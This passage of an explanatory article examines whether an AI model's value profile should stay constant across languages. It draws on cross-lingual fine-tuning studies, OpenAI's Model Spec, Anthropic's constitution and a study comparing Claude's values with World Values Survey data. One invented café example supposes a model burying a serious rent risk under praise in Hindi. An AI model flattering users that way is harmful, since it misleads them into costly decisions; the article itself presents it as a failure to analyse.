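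Training on general text gives a less uniform result. In a 2024 study by Choenni and colleagues, which Weeber and colleagues discuss, training models on text in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian shifted their cultural values by different amounts across twelve test languages. The choice of training language made little difference. The training text included news and the Bible, which favour particular answers less consistently than pairs of preferred and rejected responses do.

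### Extraversion in Korean and Chinese

A trained trait may carry over in one direction but not the other. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, trained an English model on dialogues expressing a high or low level of one Big Five trait. They subtracted the original weights from the trained ones and added the difference to Korean and Chinese versions of the same model. Unlike a steering vector, this difference changes the model's weights permanently.

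Here are the results for extraversion, from an interview that another model scored from 1 to 5:

| Model | Default | After "high" training | After "low" training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 |
| Korean | 3.15 | 4.44 | 3.00 |
| Chinese | 2.25 | 3.75 | 2.13 |

The increase was 77% as large in Korean as in English and 89% as large in Chinese, but the decrease was only 18% and 14% as large. The weak decrease in Korean can't be due to a lack of room to fall, because the default was higher in Korean than in English. The Korean percentages are probably too high, because Sun and colleagues multiplied the weight changes by 1.4 in the Korean test but used them at their normal size in English.

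If values behave like extraversion, a model trained for high self-direction and low tradition might praise independence in Korean and still defer to custom.

### Learning values from simulated conversations

Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, tried to teach models a culture's values through everyday behaviour. A large Llama model wrote both sides of English-language conversations set in China, Germany, Britain, Mexico or Japan. In one, a guard at a Chinese shopping mall offers to walk a tourist to the restroom. Labels describe the intention behind each turn, in this case respect for an older person. After filtering, Liu and colleagues trained seven smaller models jointly on the remaining 509 conversations and their labels.

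They tested the models on 44 WVS questions about social values and norms. Each prompt described a real survey respondent from one of the five countries, with details such as age, education and job, and asked the model to answer as that person. Because the prompts use this cultural framing, the study measures whether training helps a model apply such a description.

In English, Llama-3.1-8B matched the respondent's answer 39.7% of the time after training, up from 31.6%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 44.1% to 43.4%.

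Liu and colleagues then translated the questions and prompts into the main language of each country except Britain. Averaged over these languages, the six multilingual models improved, the Llama models more than the Qwen ones. So at least some of the gain carries over to other languages. But the average could improve even if the models failed in one language, such as Japanese, and retention can't be calculated for any individual language.

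Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 0.75 points in English but rose by 1.43 points in the translated test, which would give an odd retention of about −190%. The rise may have little to do with culture. As a control in English, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, and its accuracy on the survey questions rose by 1.25 points, so almost any training might have helped Qwen about as much. Llama's gain of eight points in English is too large for this explanation, but the translated test had no such control.

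### Training compared with prompts and vectors

A prompt needs no training, and a user can change it at any time. Li and colleagues needed up to 12 hours to train each of their smallest models and about 24 hours for each of the larger ones. A trained model needs no extra text in each conversation, and its values don't depend on an instruction whose effect can fade as the conversation gets longer. But a new profile would require another round of training unless the developer already had an adapter for each value.

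Liu and colleagues tried a prompt that made the model reason about a respondent's background before answering. It took six hours to cover 50 respondents per country, while the ordinary prompt covered 1,000 in three or four hours. The longer prompt was also less accurate than the ordinary one for all three models they tested.

Prompts may be the better choice for setting several traits at once. Sun and colleagues set all five personality traits together in English and compared the intended strengths with the questionnaire scores. The average correlation was 0.83 for prompts, 0.65 for the best way of combining trained weights and 0.43 for steering individual neurons. In the models' free writing, prompts and trained weights did about equally well, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.30. The trained weights interfered with one another because they overlapped. Sun and colleagues also subtracted the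 weight changes that lower a trait. This should have raised the trait, but the scores for all five traits fell below their defaults, so the training had evidently changed more than the trait.

Training to reduce toxicity also made all six of Li and colleagues' models less fluent by a standard measure, and it made the larger ones more repetitive. One model's scores on knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed in four languages, but *Breaking mBad!* reports that detoxification harmed general knowledge in another. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, steering vectors lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on a general-knowledge test, most of all in the humanities, perhaps because those questions are closest to social values.

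Training in English can change which language the model answers in. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama models to refuse harmful requests. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained only on English data, the share of its answers in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70-billion-parameter model kept answering in the right language. A Korean user of the smaller model might therefore get advice that fits the assigned value profile but is in English.

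### Training in several languages

Adding other languages to the training data may not be enough to make values consistent across languages, since the 8-billion-parameter model in the refusal study also answered in the wrong language more often after training on a balanced mixture. In Choenni and colleagues' experiments, multilingual training best preserved differences between cultures, which could be a drawback for someone who wants the same profile in every language.

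The data can be translated or original. Wu and colleagues found that translation had an average win rate of 57.5%, slightly below the 58.8% from reusing a reward model directly. They also found no noticeable improvement from combining two source languages in one reward model. *VALUEFLOW* describes a way to collect original text by extracting passages that express one of 19 Schwartz values from 10,000 web documents each in Arabic, Chinese and Korean. A developer could use these passages to teach a model how Korean writing expresses self-direction, including polite ways to refuse a parent that English advice would rarely contain.

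Self-distillation needs only the questions in each language, because the model learns from its own output. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies this method to safety, using 2,800 questions in ten languages and no answers from outside the model. For a value profile, the model's English advice could serve as the example for its Korean advice, if the English advice already follows the profile.

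Another approach is to train a model to produce similar middle-layer activations for a sentence and its translation while it learns a task, as in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025). Nobody has shown that this helps with values, and *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it would. In models that classify text, the weight changes that made representations of different languages more similar were mostly unrelated to those that improved performance on the task.

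A developer could also penalise inconsistency by adding the distance between the English and Korean profiles to the error that training reduces. None of these studies tested such a penalty on values. A model that ignored the user's priorities equally in both languages would avoid this penalty, so training would also have to penalise each language's distance from the profile the user asked for. Anthropic trains Claude on a single constitution, but Claude's values still vary by language, so using one written target doesn't guarantee consistency.

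## Should an assigned profile stay the same in every language?

Before training a model to be consistent across languages, a developer has to decide what should be consistent. This could be the ranking of values, the conduct the model recommends, or the tone of its answers. In the family-business example, the ranking puts the user's own choices before tradition, the recommended conduct is leaving the firm, and the tone includes how gently the model talks about the parents.

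### One business plan in Hindi and in Russian

Suppose the Hindi speaker and the Russian speaker in Anthropic's business-plan example both want to put their savings into a café. (The details are invented.) Both have told the model that they care more about keeping their savings safe than about fast growth, so they rank security above achievement. The plan is seriously flawed because the rent would take 40% of expected sales and the lease runs for five years.

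The Russian answer starts with the rent and advises against signing the lease. The Hindi answer first praises the menu and the work behind the plan, then explains the problem with the rent and gives the same advice. The answers differ only in tone, so both users know that they shouldn't sign, and each may well prefer their own version.

Suppose the Hindi answer is warmer still, with four paragraphs of praise for the plan and a mention of the rent near the end, as a point to keep in mind. Every sentence is true, and the model would still put security first if asked to restate the profile. But the tone is now harmful, because it leads the Hindi speaker to conclude that the plan is sound and sign the lease.

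A developer can't find that point by comparing the two texts, because readers who are used to warm praise may discount it. Here are invented average ratings of the plan, out of 10, by people who have read either a warm or a blunt answer in their own language:

| Answer | Hindi readers | Russian readers |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Blunt | 3.2 | 5.0 |

In this example, a warm answer in Hindi and a blunt one in Russian give readers almost the same impression of the plan. If both answers were warm, those impressions would differ by 1.9 points, so keeping the tone constant can make the advice less equal.

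Nobody has published real figures of this kind for Claude. Anthropic measured which values Claude expresses but not how those values affect users. It suggests asking users about their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions.

### Reasons to keep the profile constant

When people have stated their values, switching languages is no evidence that they have changed their minds. The user in the family-business example described how they want to live, and asking a question in Korean does not revise that description.

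OpenAI takes a similar view of stated priorities in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, updated on October 29, 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model that helps someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, but it must make these assumptions visible and let the person correct them.

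Another of OpenAI's examples concerns someone who has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and who later asks for a lava cake. As the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains, the model should first check whether the user wants to override the earlier instruction. So even a request that conflicts with a standing instruction doesn't silently cancel it. A question in Korean about the family business doesn't conflict with the English profile at all, which leaves even less reason to drop it. (OpenAI's examples do not involve a change of language, so this is an inference from its rules.)

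Equal treatment is a separate argument, and it also applies to people who have never stated a profile. Two people with the same plan should get equally useful advice whatever language they write in. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that OpenAI sets a comparable standard for personalization, under which users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without it. Likewise, a Hindi speaker shouldn't have to wonder whether to ask again in Russian. But this argument only requires equally good advice, which the café ratings show may need different wording.

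A bilingual migrant is a harder case. Suppose a woman who grew up in Turkey and now lives in Germany writes her profile in German, with self-direction first and tradition low. A year later, she asks in Turkish whether her ailing mother should move in with her or go into a care home. She may have been thinking of her career when she wrote the profile, and she may feel differently about caring for her mother. If so, her switch to Turkish is some evidence of what she wants.

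But she may be writing in Turkish only because the letter from her mother's doctor is in Turkish. The model can't determine which explanation is right, and OpenAI warns in the Spec that a model undermines someone's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want. The model should instead apply the profile openly, as in the example of the job offers. It can leave the decision with her by adding one sentence that says it is putting her own plans first, as she once asked, and invites her to correct this if she sees her mother's care differently.

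If she then revises the profile in Turkish, the revision should hold in German too. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction overrides an earlier one from the same person. Thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves with rules that are at least hard to undo later. The migrant might want such a rule if she knows she tends to give in whenever she discusses her family in Turkish.

### Reasons to adapt the answers

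Some value words, such as the Korean *hyo*, have no exact equivalent in other languages, so the wording of a profile may have to change for the ranking to stay the same.

The same conduct can also express different values. Suppose the café owner wants to hire a cousin. Where references are easy to check and courts enforce contracts, this may be mostly a favour to the family. Where neither is true, a cousin may be the safest person to trust with the till, so hiring one expresses a concern for security. A model that treats the hire as a favour to the family in both places would misapply the profile in the second.

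Politeness also matters. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the updated Spec includes following the relevant social and professional norms in what OpenAI calls "care". Advice that ignores those norms could offend the user or fail in practice, for instance if a Korean user wants to refuse a parent's request and the model drafts a message too impolite to send.

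These are good reasons to vary the wording, the tone and sometimes the conduct, but not to change the ranking a user has chosen.

Adapting a profile to a language is difficult when people speak that language in many countries. Suppose a user writes in French that their family expects them to house a nephew for three years while he studies in the city. The user would rather not, and hasn't mentioned where they live. Refusing might lead to an awkward phone call in Lyon, but in Dakar the user might lose the support of relatives they will need later. The user could also be a Senegalese nurse in Lyon with relatives in both places.

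A model that adapted to "French speakers" would probably adapt to whichever country supplied most of its French text. It would also have to guess at the tone, because people in Quebec tend to drop the formal *vous* sooner than people in France. Language was a poor guide to country in the tests of cultural framing, and here the model needs to know more than the country. It can ask what the family expects and what would happen if the user refused. The answers might change its recommendation, for example from refusing to offering one year, but the user's own priorities would still apply.

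### Profiles that a developer sets for everyone

When a developer sets the profile, the argument based on the user's own statement no longer applies. A user who dislikes the default values in Hindi, for example, never chose them in any language. Adapting the profile to the speakers of each language then seems more attractive, because otherwise a company would impose one ranking of values on everybody.

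The difficulty is that speakers of a language disagree with one another. Suppose 70% of them put family duty first and 30% put their own choices first. A model that adopts the majority view seems to suit most of its users. But people who ask for advice are not a random sample. If those who put their own choices first are four times as likely to ask about leaving a family firm, they make up

(0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1) = 63%

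of the people asking. The numbers are invented, but the effect is likely to be real for many personal dilemmas. Someone who agrees with the people around them has less need to consult a chatbot. The majority view would then be wrong for most of the people who receive it, and they may have nowhere else to hear a different one.

OpenAI says a model shouldn't infer from a user's politics that they want a partisan answer, though users can explicitly ask for one. In an example from the Spec, which thezvi quotes, a user who once mentioned being "a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should give the arguments of both supporters and critics. Writing in Arabic is much weaker evidence of a person's opinions than naming their party, so the same reasoning counts against a slant based on language.

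The comparison is limited because a news summary can present both sides without recommending either. Advice on a café or a nephew usually ends in a recommendation, which gives some values priority over others. A developer can reduce the problem by having the model ask about the user's priorities first, but the model still needs a default for users who don't answer.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have decided

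Anthropic writes that it isn't yet sure how much of the variation between languages is desirable. It suggests that Claude may be responding to the conversational norms of each language, which could be good, or that it may match Anthropic's intentions more closely in some languages than in others, which would give some communities worse service. Anthropic adds that it doesn't know what kinds of variation users want, and that deciding would mean weighing the views of the people who speak each language.

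Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which governs Claude's values, leaves room for those values to stay the same in every language or to vary. In it, Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and explains that by good values it does not mean "a fixed set of 'correct' values". Anthropic acknowledges that the constitution doesn't specify how Claude's core values should vary across languages.

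This makes the variation hard to evaluate. With a rule such as "always name the largest financial risk first", a tester could count violations in Hindi and Russian. When the standard is judgment, a warmer Hindi answer could be a sensible response to the reader or a failure of training, and the tester may not be able to tell which from the text. The constitution lists predictability and ease of evaluation among the things a developer partly gives up by relying on judgment.

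OpenAI is more explicit, at least about tone. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), its statement on adapting ChatGPT to different countries, allows localization to affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". With the October update, OpenAI removed most of its detailed instructions on style. According to Infobae, its reason was that style should depend on the user's language, culture and individual preferences, with those preferences inferred from the user's feedback and context.

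The rule about facts leaves open whether values may change between languages. Two answers to the Korean question could present the same facts about the firm and the parents, in the same balance, and still recommend opposite choices. In the same statement, OpenAI writes that locally relevant AI should reflect "cultural norms and values", but doesn't explain how far this may change a recommendation. It promises to tell users when it omits information for legal reasons or adds information. Users might never learn of a change in priorities, because it involves neither.

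Governments are also involved in localization, and have asked OpenAI to work with them on building localized systems. A pilot in Estonia adapts ChatGPT for students to the local curriculum and teaching methods, which seems uncontroversial. A government that wanted a localized model to rank obedience above independence would be a harder case. OpenAI's fixed limits forbid uses such as persecution, mass surveillance and undermining human autonomy, but a mild preference for obedience in family advice might not violate any of them.

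These are statements of intention. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec.

### Whose values does a single specification carry?

If a developer's profile stays the same everywhere, it matters a great deal whose values went into it. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared the default values of Claude Sonnet 4 with those of people in 90 countries. The model answered 55 WVS questions five times each. Pourdavood chose these questions because countries disagree strongly about them, so the results don't describe Claude's values on less divisive subjects.

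Claude's answers correlated most closely with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Libya last, at 0.28. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of all 90 national averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02.

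Scoring beyond every population sounds more extreme than it is, because the study, like Khan and colleagues' test, compares one respondent's answers with national averages. One question asked whether people would object to drug addicts as neighbours, with 1 for objecting and 2 for not objecting. Claude scored 2, and the highest national average was 1.64, which means that 64% of people in that country gave the same answer as Claude. Claude's answer counted as beyond every population even though most people there agreed with it. It is unusual, though, to give so many such answers at once.

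Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay. Some versions began with "I'm writing to you from" followed by the name of one of 12 countries. A second instance of Claude then placed the advice on the survey's scale. For the 11 countries with survey data, naming the country did not change the advice's position on the scale in three quarters of the 545 comparisons. The advice moved towards the country's own values in 83 cases and away from them in 55. Claude answered each version only once, so some of those changes are probably random.

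Claude gave a clear recommendation in 80% of the cases about gender and family, but in only 13% of those about moral questions such as abortion. On those questions, it usually presented several views and leaned towards one. It left the matter to the user's own values or culture in 3.5% of all cases.

A user in Bangladesh therefore gets much the same guidance on family obligations as a user in Sweden. According to Pourdavood, a universalist would welcome this because everyone gets advice based on equality and personal autonomy, while a pluralist would object that the advice neglects the circumstances in which people have to live.

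The pluralist's objection is partly about conduct, which the study wasn't designed to detect changes in. The judge recorded the value that Claude's advice implied and how directly Claude expressed it. If Claude had told a father in Egypt to support his son but to be careful about whom he told, that would have been a sensible adaptation to local risks, but it would have received the same value score as the advice to a Swedish father. The finding is therefore good evidence that the ranking stayed constant but weak evidence that the practical advice did.

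It is also weak evidence about the constitution. Sonnet 4 predates the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, and Pourdavood matched the questions to older principles. The study did not compare Sonnet 4 with a similar model trained without a constitution, so the general training text could have produced the same values. The study also varied only the country that users named, not the language they wrote in.

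Pourdavood worries that a constitution written within the culture that dominates the training text will reinforce that culture's values, and calls for authors from more of the world. An earlier experiment in public participation used input from about 1,000 Americans for a version of Claude's constitution. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that over 1,000 people worldwide largely agreed with the company's Model Spec, and that the company made changes where they didn't. Spread evenly over the 90 countries in Pourdavood's comparison, 1,000 people would be about 11 per country, too few to represent the disagreements within any of them.

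People also agree more easily on principles than on priorities. The updated Spec rests on five values, including human agency and care. Few people would object to any of them, as thezvi points out, but they often conflict. A Korean parent and the child who wants to leave the firm could both endorse the whole list and still disagree about what the model should recommend.

Users who disagree with the default can still assign their own profile. Pourdavood didn't test such profiles, but expects richer descriptions of a user's norms might shift Claude's responses more than a single sentence about where the user lives.
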